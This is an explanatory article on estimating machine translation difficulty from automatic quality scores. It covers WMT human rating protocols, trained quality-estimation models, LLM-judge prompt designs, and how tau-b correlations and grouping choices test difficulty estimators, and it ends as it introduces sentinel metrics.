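# Automatic quality scores as a measure of translation difficulty

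## What it means for a text to be hard to translate

Translation difficulty describes how well or badly a text translates, whichever system is used. Machine translation researchers usually define it by the expected quality of the text's translation into a given language, where lower expected quality means a more difficult text. Bilingual raters can score the translations, but their time is expensive, so many projects use software instead. They translate each text and score the result with either a quality-estimation (QE) model, which uses only the source text and the translation, or a large language model (LLM) acting as a judge. They then treat low scores as a sign that the text is hard.

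The need for such scores became clear at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers collect translations from many systems and pay people to score them from 0 to 100. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) re-examined the human scores from 2024 and found that the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100, and that almost every source text had at least one translation in that range. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, described the best English-to-Spanish output as "close to flawless". When scores are this high, strong systems can differ by only a few points, and their developers have few errors to learn from.

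In 2025 the organisers looked for harder material, partly by keeping the news, speech and social-media documents that a trained model predicted to be difficult. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that even the top system often scored below 90 on a segment, the unit of text that raters score (here about 100 words). The best system's average was 11.5 for English to Maasai, and for the other language pairs it ranged from 82.0 (English to Egyptian Arabic) to 94.5 (English to Bhojpuri). For most segments, at least one system still produced a translation that scored above 90, though it was rarely the same system throughout.

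For the November 2026 edition, WMT (2026) planned to have people score every system except broken outliers, and to show raters several translations at once. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The organisers also attached instructions to each text, such as a glossary or a required level of formality. Ignoring an instruction counts as a translation error, so an otherwise easy text can now be hard to translate because of its instructions.

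Scores from LLM judges give a rough idea of how well late-2026 systems do on the new test. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) had two judges score translations for 20 of the 23 language pairs. GPT-6.1-Sol averaged 89.5, Claude Opus 5.5 89.2 and Gemini 4 Argon 87.1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, at 92.6, but was also one of the two judges. The same four systems scored between 94.6 and 96.8 on translation between English and other languages in FLORES-200, an older test set. The 2026 texts therefore seem to leave more room for improvement, although the two tests cover different languages, and a 90 from an LLM judge may not mean the same as a 90 from a human rater.

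### Difficulty as the quality of a translation

Proietti and colleagues start by defining difficulty for a single translation. The difficulty score d(m, l, x) of a text x, for a system m and a target language l, is the quality score of m's translation of x into l. A lower difficulty score therefore means a harder text. The "system" may also be a human translator. In their example, one system translates two texts into the same language, and a rater gives the first translation 60 and the second 90. The first text is then more difficult for that system and language.

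A single score depends partly on chance. The same system might word the translation differently on another run, and another rater might give the same translation a higher score. A user wants to know the expected quality before translating, so the task is to predict d without access to the translation. Proietti and colleagues call this *difficulty estimation*. Averaging d over several systems gives one number per text and language, and averaging over languages as well gives one number per text. These averages are convenient but lose information. Suppose two systems score 95 and 55 on one text, and 75 each on another. Both texts average 75, but the first is hard for only one of the systems.

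The difficulty of a text appears to depend partly on who translates it. Proietti and colleagues compared four systems and one human translator on the WMT 2024 texts using Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the texts have the same order of difficulty for two translators and is close to 0 when the two orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.151 to 0.221 between pairs of systems, and from 0.109 to 0.137 between the human and each system. If no scores were tied, 0.221 would mean that two systems put about 61 percent of text pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Inconsistent rating and the crowding of scores near 100 probably lower all these figures, so the true overlap is likely larger. Even so, the texts that are hard for current systems are a poor guide to those that are hard for a professional translator.

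Difficulty also depends on the target language. A translator rendering English "you" in German must choose between a formal and an informal pronoun, but one working into modern Swedish rarely has to. At WMT 2025, the English texts came from one pool for all target languages, and the best system averaged 90.9 into Ukrainian and 11.5 into Maasai. Kocmi and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores across languages because the raters and systems differ, but strict raters alone cannot explain a gap of almost 80 points.

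Proietti and colleagues concede that difficulty should ideally be a property of the source text, independent of any translator. They adopt the narrower notion because they want to find texts that current systems translate badly. A difficulty ranking therefore becomes outdated as systems improve, because texts that were hard can become easy and their order of difficulty may change.

The definition also doesn't distinguish between causes of difficulty. A long sentence, an idiom, a rare technical term and a garbled transcript can all lower the score by the same amount. The best English-to-Estonian system at WMT 2025 averaged 96.8 on literary texts and 71.0 on speech, and the organisers suspect that errors in the automatic transcripts used as source texts lowered the speech score. Someone deciding which texts to send to a human translator would want to find the garbled transcripts, while someone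 building a test of translation skill might prefer to exclude them.

### The human scores behind the definition

Raters can score a translation's quality in several ways. The simplest is direct assessment (DA), in which a rater reads the translation and gives it one number, usually from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each error in the translation, label it minor or major, and assign it a category such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula then gives each error a penalty based on its severity and category, and the sum of the penalties is the score.

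Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT adopted in 2024, combines direct assessment with the error marking used in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Raters mark each error as minor or major, without categorizing it, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. On this scale, 0 means nonsense, 33 substantial issues, 66 small issues and 100 a perfect translation. Marking the errors first should make raters' scores more consistent than under direct assessment alone.

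A system might translate the German sentence "Der Vertrag endet am 3. Mai, wenn ihn niemand verlängert" as "The contract ends on 3 March if nobody extend it". The wrong month is a major mistranslation, and "extend" is a minor grammar error. With a penalty of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, the MQM score is −6. An ESA rater marks the same two errors, then weighs them to choose an overall score. The translation is readable but gets the most important fact wrong, so the rater might give it 50.

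Longer texts pull the two protocols apart. The ESA figures below are illustrative, since a rater has some freedom in choosing them.

| Translation | MQM total | Plausible ESA score |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence above | −6 | 50 |
| Five sentences, each with two such errors | −30 | 50 |
| Five sentences, with errors only in the first | −6 | 80 |

If a system makes r errors per word and the average penalty is w, the expected MQM total for a text of n words is −(r × w × n). The total penalty therefore grows in proportion to length, even when the quality of each sentence stays the same. An ESA score has a fixed range, and the rater judges the segment as a whole, so a longer text with the same density of errors can keep the same score.

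The WMT 2024 data fit this account. Proietti and colleagues used the number of tokens (words and punctuation marks) in a text as a crude predictor of difficulty. Its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.121 under ESA and 0.222 under MQM. Length does not explain the whole increase, because the MQM scores covered different language pairs and most other predictors also did better against them. But the correlation for the best trained predictor rose by less, from 0.182 to 0.246. The ESA correlation for token count is also above zero, as expected, because a long text has more chances for a serious mistake. Anyone who ranks texts by MQM totals should decide beforehand whether to divide by length. The total is better for estimating how much correction a document will need, and the rate per word is better for finding which kind of writing is translated badly.

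Translations score well under all of these protocols mainly by avoiding errors. Literary texts received the highest scores at WMT 2025, which surprised the organisers. They had not selected those texts for difficulty, and they point out that a translation can have no marked errors and still lose the author's voice. A novel may therefore look easy on these scales even though few literary translators would call it easy.

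Human scores are also noisy. The Tencent team asked ten professional annotators to score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. If raters err independently, the difference between two raters' scores for the same translation has a standard deviation of about 22 points, so even the gap between 60 and 90 in the earlier example could arise by chance. Agreement also varies widely between rating teams. On segments that every rater at WMT 2025 scored, the correlation between raters was 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic and 0.23 for English to Chinese. More ratings would help, but the 7,740 that the organisers collected for English to Italian already took about 217 hours, at about 101 seconds each.

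Contrastive Error Span Annotation (cESA) is meant to produce steadier scores for less money. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), the rater sees a source document with several translations side by side, marks minor and major errors in each, and scores each translation in steps of 5 points. Written descriptions define the scale. For instance, a translation scoring 85 to 100 conveys the complete meaning and needs almost no proofreading, while one scoring 45 to 60 conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. Raters can return to earlier screens and change their scores.

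The team tested this on English-to-Japanese translations of 97 segments from WMT 2025. Each segment had nine machine translations and one by professional translators. When raters saw three translations on the screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. Individual raters did not become more consistent, as their repeat scores differed by 10.5 points instead of 9.7. Seeing a stronger translation on the same screen led raters to score a translation about half a point lower on average.

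These gains matter most for comparing systems. According to WMT (2026), the conference also ranks automatic graders against cESA scores this year. A difficulty ranking, however, compares source texts, and seeing three translations of the same text does little to help a rater score different texts consistently. A rater who is strict with one document may mark down every translation of it, and the document will then look hard when scores are averaged over systems. The written anchors and a second rater reduce this risk somewhat.

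### Three routes to a difficulty score

People want difficulty scores to build harder tests, choose training data, and send hard texts to a stronger system or a human translator. They cannot collect human scores for every text in any of these cases, so they need a substitute for d.

The most direct substitute is to translate the text with one system and score the result with an automatic grader. If t(m, l, x) is the translation and g is the grader, the difficulty score is g(x, t(m, l, x)). This score stays close to the definition and suits a user who cares about that one system, but it is also affected by the system's quirks and the grader's mistakes. Computing it is quality estimation if the user delivers that same translation, and difficulty estimation if the user draws a conclusion about another translation of the text.

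A second method is to have several systems translate the text and average the grades, which gives (1/M) × Σ g(x, t(m, l, x)) for M systems. Proietti and colleagues call this an artificial crowd, and used three general-purpose LLMs and one dedicated translation model. Averaging limits the effect of one system's odd failure, since each grade counts for only a quarter of the score, but it does not reduce an error that the grader makes on all four translations.

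One can also predict difficulty from the source text alone. The predictor can be as simple as a word count, or it can be a model trained on human scores of past translations to predict which texts tend to be translated badly. Such a model doesn't take a translation as input, so its score cannot reflect how a particular system translated the text. It also gives a text the same score for every target language unless its input names the language.

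The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Ranking 10,000 texts for eight target languages with four systems requires 320,000 translations, and the grader has to score each one. A predictor that uses only the source text runs 10,000 times.

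## How a trained model or an LLM judge scores a translation

Any method that scores difficulty from translations needs a grader, either a trained model or an LLM judge. A trained model is a neural network built only to score translations and fitted to a large collection of human scores. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to reply with a score or a list of errors. Someone comparing translation systems can average thousands of grades per system, so a crude scale or a noisy judge has less effect. A difficulty ranking has only a few grades for each text, so how the grader produces its scores matters much more.

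### Trained models

COMETKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues presented in *CometKiwi* (2022), has the basic design of a trained QE model. It joins the translation and the source text into one sequence and feeds it to a multilingual encoder, a network pretrained on text in many languages. The encoder turns each token into a vector. Because it processes both texts together, the vector for an English word can reflect the German word it translates. Each encoder layer produces its own set of vectors, and COMETKiwi combines these sets in a weighted sum with learned weights. The first token is a marker that stands for the whole input. Its combined vector goes to a regression head, a small two-layer network that outputs a single predicted score, ŷ.

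Training adjusts the network to make ½(y − ŷ)² small, where y is the human score and ŷ is the network's prediction. Some versions add a second loss for labelling each translated word as OK or BAD. Training began with 657,000 direct assessments of translations in 24 language pairs, then continued with data collected for quality estimation, including MQM scores. Only the first stage used reference translations, so the finished model needs just the source and the translation. For a language pair without training data, 500 scored examples were enough to improve the results.

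A model trained to minimise squared loss learns to predict the average human score for inputs like the one it is given. If it cannot distinguish a correct translation of a rare idiom from a wrong one, its best prediction is the score that translations of such sentences usually get. A good translation of a kind of text that is usually hard to translate may therefore score too low.

xCOMET adds error marking to this design. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, took the architecture of a larger COMETKiwi from Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues' *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (2023) and gave it two heads. One predicts a score for the whole segment, and the other labels every piece of the translation as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. The loss is (1 − λ) × (squared error of the score) + λ × (loss on the labels), and the team changed λ as training went on. In the first phase the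 model learned only to predict scores, from about a million direct assessments. In the second, λ was 0.983 and the model learned mostly to mark errors, from 176,000 MQM annotations. In the last, λ fell to 0.055 and the model returned mainly to scores, using about 25,000 of the best annotations.

The software merges neighbouring error labels into spans and converts the spans into a second score. This score is (25 − e)/25, where e = (minor errors) + 5 × (major errors) + 10 × (critical errors). If e is 25 or more, the score is 0. If a reference is available, xCOMET runs on the translation three times, once with the source, once with the reference, and once with both. The final score is a weighted average of the scores from the source-only run (1/9) and the other two runs (1/3 each), and the error-span score (2/9).

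The spans are useful mainly for checking a difficulty ranking. If a text ranks near the bottom, a reader can see which words lowered its score and whether they are a misread idiom or a garbled name. The marking is fairly reliable for blatant errors. When the team swapped numbers in good English translations, the larger xCOMET model marked no errors in 2.9 percent of the Chinese-to-English cases and at least one error in every Hebrew-to-English case.

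Google's MetricX predicts a score without marking errors. Its scale follows MQM, so 0 is best and higher numbers are worse. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) describe the 2024 version in *MetricX-24*. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on direct assessments and then on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores. Before the first stage, they standardised each rater's scores to make strict and lenient raters comparable. They also added artificial bad translations, because human-scored data contain too few of some kinds. Given a translation and a copy with text missing, the previous version rated the complete one better only 58 percent of the time, close to chance, while the new version did so 96 percent of the time. If a metric overlooks missing sentences, a text that systems tend to cut short could look easy to translate.

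MetricX-25 replaced the underlying model with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight LLM. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025) turned it into an encoder with a regression head and added to the input the names of the languages and the type of score to predict, "MQM" or "ESA". They also removed the old upper limit of 25, since MQM penalties for long segments can exceed it. Long texts should look harder when the model predicts MQM scores, for the reason given in the previous section. ESA scores should depend less on length, because the model learned to predict them from direct assessments on a fixed scale.

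A reference translation gives the grader a third text to compare, but it makes little difference for recent models. MetricX-25 put 57.7 percent of Japanese-to-Chinese translation pairs in the same order as human raters with a reference, and 56.7 percent without one. For English to Spanish, the figures were 69.1 percent with a reference and 69.3 percent without. xCOMET was slightly better at detecting hallucinations (translations with content unrelated to the source) without a reference. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that some of the invented text overlapped with the reference and so scored higher.

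Most people who rank texts by difficulty have no references, since commissioning them would mean translating every text first. The origin of any existing references is worth checking, because a weak reference can lower the score of every translation of its text and so make the text look hard. WMT, for example, announced that any references for 2026 would be machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected.

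### Three ways to prompt an LLM judge

The simplest way to prompt an LLM judge is to ask for a number. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) introduced GEMBA, whose prompt names the two languages, gives the source and the translation, and asks for a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). The prompt contains no examples, and each segment gets its own request. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) still used nearly the same wording with the Qwen-3, Olmo-3 and Gemma-4 model families.

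*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) prompts GPT-4 to list the errors in a translation instead of scoring it directly. The prompt includes a list of error categories, definitions of critical, major and minor errors, and three worked examples that stay the same for every language pair. Software then adds up penalties for the errors. A later version, *GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025), sets the penalties at 25 for a critical error, 5 for a major one, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation.

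The list of error categories can lead the judge to mark errors in correct translations. An early prompt included "locale convention", meant for date and currency formats and the like, and the judge used it for 32 percent of the errors it marked. One of them was the word "euros" in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an admission fee. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of these errors moved to other categories and the rest disappeared. With the old prompt, texts about prices might have looked harder to translate than they were.

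A checklist or rubric divides quality into separate aspects and describes each level of the scale in words. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, combine this with error marking. Their judge, GPT-4.1 mini, checks accuracy by comparing the source and the translation, then fluency and consistency from the translation alone. It rates each error from 1 (a slight change of wording) to 4 (a distortion that makes the translation unfaithful). The score is the negative sum of these ratings.

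The table below compares how the designs score the contract sentence from the previous section, whose translation has the wrong month and "extend" instead of "extends". The scores are invented for illustration. The last column is for a segment of five sentences, each with two such errors.

| Design | Output for one sentence | Score | Score for five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | One number | 60 | 60 |
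| Marked errors | Mistranslation, major; grammar, minor | −6 | −30 |
| Rubric | Accuracy error, level 3; fluency error, level 1 | −4 | −20 |
| xCOMET's error spans | One major, one minor | 0.76 | 0 |

As with the human protocols, only the direct score stays the same when the segment gets longer. The xCOMET score reaches its minimum, so a worse segment would get the same score.

The marked-error score also depends heavily on the severity label given to a single error. In the GEMBA-MQM prompt, a critical error prevents comprehension, a major error disrupts the flow, and a minor error does not disrupt it. A sentence with the wrong month reads smoothly and is easy to understand, but it is false. A judge that follows the definitions literally could call the error minor, for a total of −2, while one that considers the consequences could call it critical, for a total of −26. This ambiguity most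 affects texts full of dates, doses and prices.

Researchers often choose between the designs based on ease of use. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked translations of Pali texts by how urgently a person should review them. It used direct scores on the grounds that a single number is easier to calibrate as a risk signal than a list of errors.

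### Ties and repeated runs

Direct scores tend to cluster on a few values. Kocmi and Federmann counted the scores GPT-4 gave the WMT 2022 translations when it had no reference. It scored 60.6 percent of them at 95, 14.1 percent at 100 and 13.0 percent at 90. The full list of frequencies implies that two translations picked at random would tie about 41 percent of the time.

The repeated scores of 95 hardly affect a comparison of systems, since a better system gets more of them. But if someone graded one translation each of 10,000 texts this way, about 6,000 texts would be tied. Low scores are more useful for ranking. About 9.5 percent were 80 or below, so they could still be used to identify roughly the hardest tenth of the texts. Newer models may spread their scores differently, so plotting the distribution is worthwhile before relying on a ranking.

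Scores based on marked errors tie at the top of the scale, because every translation without a marked error gets 0. Trained models output decimal scores, which rarely tie, but a difference in the third decimal place is no evidence that one text is harder than another.

Averaging scores from repeated runs breaks some ties and reduces random variation. Junczys-Dowmunt had GPT-4.1 mini score each segment ten times, removed scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, and took a weighted average of the rest. Suppose a judge rated a wrong month as a major error (6 penalty points) in seven runs and a critical error (26 points) in three. A plain average would be (7 × 6 + 3 × 26)/10 = 12 points, which reflects the uncertainty about severity better than either 6 or 26. Averaging helps only if the runs differ. Kocmi and Federmann got identical answers when they repeated a run with an older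 GPT model at temperature zero, the setting that removes randomness from the output.

Asking the same judge again cannot remove an error that it makes every time, so some projects combine different judges. One panel in the Pali study averaged three LLMs' scores for each translation, excluding the model that had produced that translation.

### Batching, reasoning and context: the case of Pterodactyl

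Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, set out to build a very cheap judge for WMT 2026. Their system sends GPT-5.4 up to 20 segments in one request, all from the same translation system and language pair. It asks for a score for each segment, without a list of errors or a justification, and turns off the model's reasoning mode. Scoring the official test data took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens.

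Scoring a batch of segments in one prompt saves tokens, partly because the instructions aren't repeated for each segment. But it may also make a segment's score depend on the others in the batch. A mediocre translation could score higher among bad ones than among good ones, much as human raters in the contrastive ESA experiment scored a translation slightly lower beside a stronger one. This would matter most for a difficulty ranking if each batch held consecutive segments of one document, because their scores would then shift together. Rescoring a sample in newly shuffled batches would show how large the effect is.

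Garland and Berger chose their prompt by testing how well its scores separated error-free translations from the rest. They counted a translation as error-free if its human ESA score was at least 85 and the rater had marked no errors. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random error-free translation scores higher than a random faulty one, with ties counting as half. Among prompts with similar results, they looked for one that still worked if the cut-off score moved a little, then chose the one with the lowest cost and delay.

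This is a sensible test for deciding which translations need review, but it doesn't measure how well the judge ranks the faulty ones. A judge that gave every good translation 95 and every faulty one 40 would get a perfect result, but its scores would not show which of the hard texts was hardest. Anyone who adapts the method to measure difficulty should also measure rank correlation among the low-scoring texts.

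They used the same procedure to decide to switch reasoning off. Since they took the cheapest of several similar options, reasoning probably added little on their two main development sets, English to Chinese and English to German. They could not establish whether a newer model would do better on very rare languages, so they also submitted a variant that uses GPT-5.6 Terra with low reasoning effort for Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. They had no human scores for Northern Sámi, so they made a test set by adding random omissions, insertions and punctuation errors to 1,000 segments. These errors are probably easier to spot than a real system's mistakes. In this variant, Ligurian and German scores are also on different scales because they come from different judges.

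The judge may also need more context than one segment. The WMT 2026 segments are several sentences long and come from documents that the human raters could see. In *Nvidia-Nemo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission*, Yan, Ding and colleagues compared two ways of grading whole documents: splitting them into sentences for a trained model, or giving the full text to an LLM. Splitting worked more consistently across language pairs on the 2023 and 2024 test sets.

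FACET gives the whole translated document only to its consistency check, which looks for names and terms that change within the document. Adding this check changed the scores of 10.1 percent of the items but not the overall ranking of systems. A difficulty ranking depends on the item scores, so some texts could move up or down in it. Kim and colleagues caution that the model had difficulty tracking recurring terms over long documents. They also had to instruct the judge to ignore "um" and "uh" in speech transcripts, which it had been marking as errors.

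### What "Beyond Prompts" found

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) tested these design choices against the judgments of professional linguists. They used 300 English segments from WMT 2024 and 2025, each with two Russian translations. Three experts marked the errors in every translation, using five levels of severity, and the marks of two of them served as the standard. The team measured the share of expert-marked errors that a judge found (recall), the share of the judge's marks that matched an expert's (precision), the harmonic mean of the two (F1), and how often the judge and the experts preferred the same translation of a pair.

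With GPT-5.2 as the judge, replacing the original GEMBA-MQM prompt with a detailed one that included short examples of each error type raised F1 from 27.0 to 39.3. Adding full worked examples based on ordinary WMT annotations lowered F1 to 37.0, but adding two that experts had agreed on, chosen to cover most error types and severities, raised it to 44.8. Brief instructions with the same two examples, a combination named ORBIT-SC, scored slightly higher, at 45.7.

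In ORBIT-MC, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each mark the errors, and Claude then merges the three reports. Its F1 was 52.1, compared with 50.8 for merging three runs of a single model, so most of the gain over ORBIT-SC came from having several reports rather than from using different models.

| Grader | F1 for marked errors | Same preference as experts | Cost per 10,000 translations |
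|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 24.3 | 58.3% | – |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 31.3 | 58.7% | – |
| ORBIT-SC with Gemini 3 Flash | 43.4 | 68.0% | $20 |
| ORBIT-SC with GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 67.0% | $85 |
| ORBIT-SC with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9 | 74.7% | $385 |
| ORBIT-MC | 52.1 | 69.3% | $1,720 |
| A third expert | 45.5 | 75.3% | $48,920 |

Although another grader was best at finding errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own came closest to the experts' preferences when ranking translations, and it cost less than a quarter as much as ORBIT-MC. With 300 pairs, each percentage in that column has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the gap between ORBIT-MC and the two cheapest versions of ORBIT-SC could be due to chance.

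Showing the judge both translations at once generally improved its preferences. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rose from 68.0 to 73.3 percent. As with human raters, this helps more with choosing between systems than with ranking texts. The whole column has the same limitation, because the two translations in each pair share a source and therefore its length, subject and style.

The judges also marked far more errors than some human raters do. On English-to-Italian data from WMT 2025, ORBIT-SC found 60.1 percent of the errors in the human annotation, but only 11.6 percent of the errors it marked matched a human-marked one. Popov and colleagues attribute this to the sparse marking in that data. If the extra marks fell evenly across texts, the ranking of the texts would stay the same. The number of marks also varies between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about 12 errors per translation where an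 expert marked about 5, so penalty totals from different judges need rescaling before averaging.

Cost limits these improvements. At the prices in the table, and for segments of similar length, the 320,000 grades in the earlier example would cost $640 with Gemini 3 Flash, $2,720 with GPT-5.4 and about $55,000 with ORBIT-MC. One pass by professional linguists would cost nearly $1.6 million.

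## How to test whether a score tracks difficulty

Researchers check a grader by comparing its scores with human scores for the same translations, which they call meta-evaluation. Most of these checks, including the preference test that Popov and colleagues ran, test whether the grader can pick the better of two translations of one text. A grader that does this well can still be bad at ranking texts by difficulty, which requires it to score translations of hard texts lower than translations of easy ones.

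Suppose two systems translate four texts, and human raters and a grader score the translations. A source-only estimator also gives each text a number without using any translation.

| Text | Human, system 1 | Human, system 2 | Grader, system 1 | Grader, system 2 | Source-only estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 80 | 75 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 92 | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| C | 70 | 75 | 70 | 74 | 80 |
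| D | 60 | 50 | 90 | 85 | 55 |

The grader scores the better translation of every text higher. But it gives its highest scores to text D, which both systems translated worst, and its lowest to text B, which both translated well. This could happen if D is a contract whose smooth legal prose hides the mistakes, and B is a chat full of slang that the grader marks down even when the translation is right. The source-only estimator ranks D last and A and B highest, much as the human raters do, but it cannot rank translations of the same text.

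### Kendall's tau-b

Kendall's tau-b measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same texts. A pair of texts is concordant if the human scores and the grader's scores put the two texts in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. If, among all pairs of texts, P are concordant, Q are discordant and none are tied, tau-b is (P − Q)/(P + Q).

Four texts make six pairs. For system 1, the grader scores A higher than B and C, as the human raters do, but it gets the other four pairs wrong. Its tau-b is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. For system 2, the grader gets only A and C in the right order, so its tau-b is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

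Ties change the denominator. If T_h pairs are tied only in the human scores and T_g only in the grader's, then

tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T_h) × (P + Q + T_g)).

Pairs tied in both sets drop out of the formula. Suppose an LLM judge scores system 1's translations 95, 95, 95 and 60, which gives three concordant pairs and three ties. Its tau-b is then 3/√(3 × 6) = 0.71. Breaking those ties at random would lower it to 0.5 on average. Tau-b therefore gives an advantage to judges that use few values, so comparing such a judge with a trained model that produces decimal scores is slightly unfair to the model.

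Ties in the human scores also limit how high an estimator can score. An estimator with no ties of its own can reach at most √(1 − t), where t is the share of text pairs that the human raters tied. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) reports that 77 percent of the English-to-Spanish translations in the WMT 2024 MQM data had no marked errors. If that share were the same for every system, 59 percent of text pairs would tie at zero errors, and an estimator that ranked the remaining pairs perfectly would score at most 0.64.

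*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) objects that tau-b gives no credit for predicting a tie. In its example, the human penalties for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One grader gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one pair wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which wrongly ranks the four perfect translations against each other. Their tau-b values are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77. The paper argues instead for pairwise accuracy (acc_eq), the share of all pairs that a grader correctly orders or ties, which is 0.93 for the first grader and 0.60 for the second. Acc_eq makes sense for comparing translations, but someone looking for the hardest texts might still choose the second grader because it puts the two faulty translations in the right order.

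Trained models rarely produce exact ties, so acc_eq would put them at a disadvantage. Deutsch and his co-authors correct for this with tie calibration, which searches for a threshold and treats any smaller difference between two scores as a tie. The best threshold depends on the data. For one metric, the best threshold for Chinese-to-English translations from 2021 worked poorly on those from 2022, probably because the share of human ties had risen from 23 to 41 percent. A threshold also doesn't give a usable ranking of texts. For example, if scores up to one point apart count as tied, 1 ties with 2 and 2 ties with 3, but 1 does not tie with 3.

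### Grouping by item and grouping by system

Tau-b needs a list of scores to compare, and the choice of list decides what the test measures. Let h_ij be the human score and g_ij the grader's score for system i's translation of text j, with N systems and M texts. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish three options:

- Grouping by item takes the N translations of one text, computes the correlation between h and g, and averages the result over the M texts.
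- Grouping by system takes one system's translations of all M texts, computes the correlation, and averages over the N systems.
- No grouping computes a single correlation over all N × M translations.

In the example, grouping the sixteen scores by item gives a perfect 1, because the grader ranks the two translations of every text correctly. Grouping the same scores by system gives −0.5, the average of −0.33 and −0.67.

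WMT has mostly grouped by item when testing graders on single segments. This keeps a grader from doing well simply by giving long texts low scores. As *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* points out, length and other features of the source are part of what makes a text difficult, so a test of difficulty estimators has to leave them in. Its measure, the difficulty estimation correlation (DEC), groups by system:

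DEC = (1/|L|) × Σ_l (1/|M_l|) × Σ_m τ_b(D̂_m,l , D_m,l).

Here L is the set of target languages and M_l is the set of systems that translate into language l. D_m,l lists the human scores of system m's translations into l, one per text, and D̂_m,l lists the estimator's scores for the same texts. The formula averages tau-b over the systems for each language and then over the languages, so a language with 19 systems has the same weight as one with 11. MetricX scores need their sign reversed before tau-b is computed.

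The source-only estimator in the example has a tau-b of 1 for system 1. For system 2 it gets one pair wrong, because that system translated B slightly better than A, and its tau-b is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Its DEC is therefore 0.83. No ranking without ties can score higher, because the two systems order A and B differently. An estimator that gave A and B the same score would have a tau-b of 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91 for each system, so a tie again raises the result.

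Real systems disagree far more, which keeps DEC values low. On the WMT 2024 data with ESA scores, random numbers had a DEC of 0.003. An oracle given each text's average human score in each language reached only 0.301, and one limited to a single score per text across all languages reached 0.224. The trained predictor's 0.182 is much closer to that limit than to 1. Anyone who reports a DEC should also report the matching oracle's DEC, because the limit depends on the systems, the languages and how noisy the human ratings were.

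Small tests can also mislead. If an estimator's scores are unrelated to the human scores and there are no ties, the standard error of tau is about 0.07 for 100 texts and 0.02 for 1,000. With 100 texts and one system, a DEC of 0.18 would be fairly clear evidence of some relationship, but it would not be enough to show that the estimator is better than one with a DEC of 0.12. Adding systems helps less than adding texts, because every system translates the same texts and the estimator makes the same mistakes on them.

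The grader in the example scored the same translations as the human raters, so the example tests quality estimation. A test of a difficulty ranking should take the scores in D̂ from the source text or from translations by other systems. Otherwise the result will overstate how well the ranking works on a new system.

Grouping by item cannot test a source-only estimator, because it gives every translation of a text the same score and tau-b is then 0/0. Software leaves these undefined groups out of the average, and Deutsch et al. showed how to exploit this. When they rounded the scores of an early version of MetricX into a small number of equal-width steps, many texts whose translations were hard to tell apart became all ties and dropped out, and the average over the remaining texts rose by a large margin. An LLM judge can benefit in the same way unintentionally, since GPT-4 with the GEMBA prompt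 tied 69.6 percent of the English-to-German pairs from 2022. The problem is much rarer when grouping by system, because a grader would have to give hundreds of different texts the same score.

Acc_eq is always defined, but its values also need to be compared with a baseline. On the same English-to-German data, calling every pair a tie scored 0.534, and the best real metric scored 0.605.

### What the sentinel metrics exposed

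If a test of graders rewards guessing how difficult the source is, a model that only guesses should do well on it. Stefano Perrella and four colleagues built such models in 2024 and called them sentinel metrics. Each is trained to predict human quality scores from deliberately incomplete information. One is given only the source text, another only the reference translation, and a third only the translation being scored. The first two give all translations of a text the same score, so a test meant to measure how well graders judge translations should rank them last.

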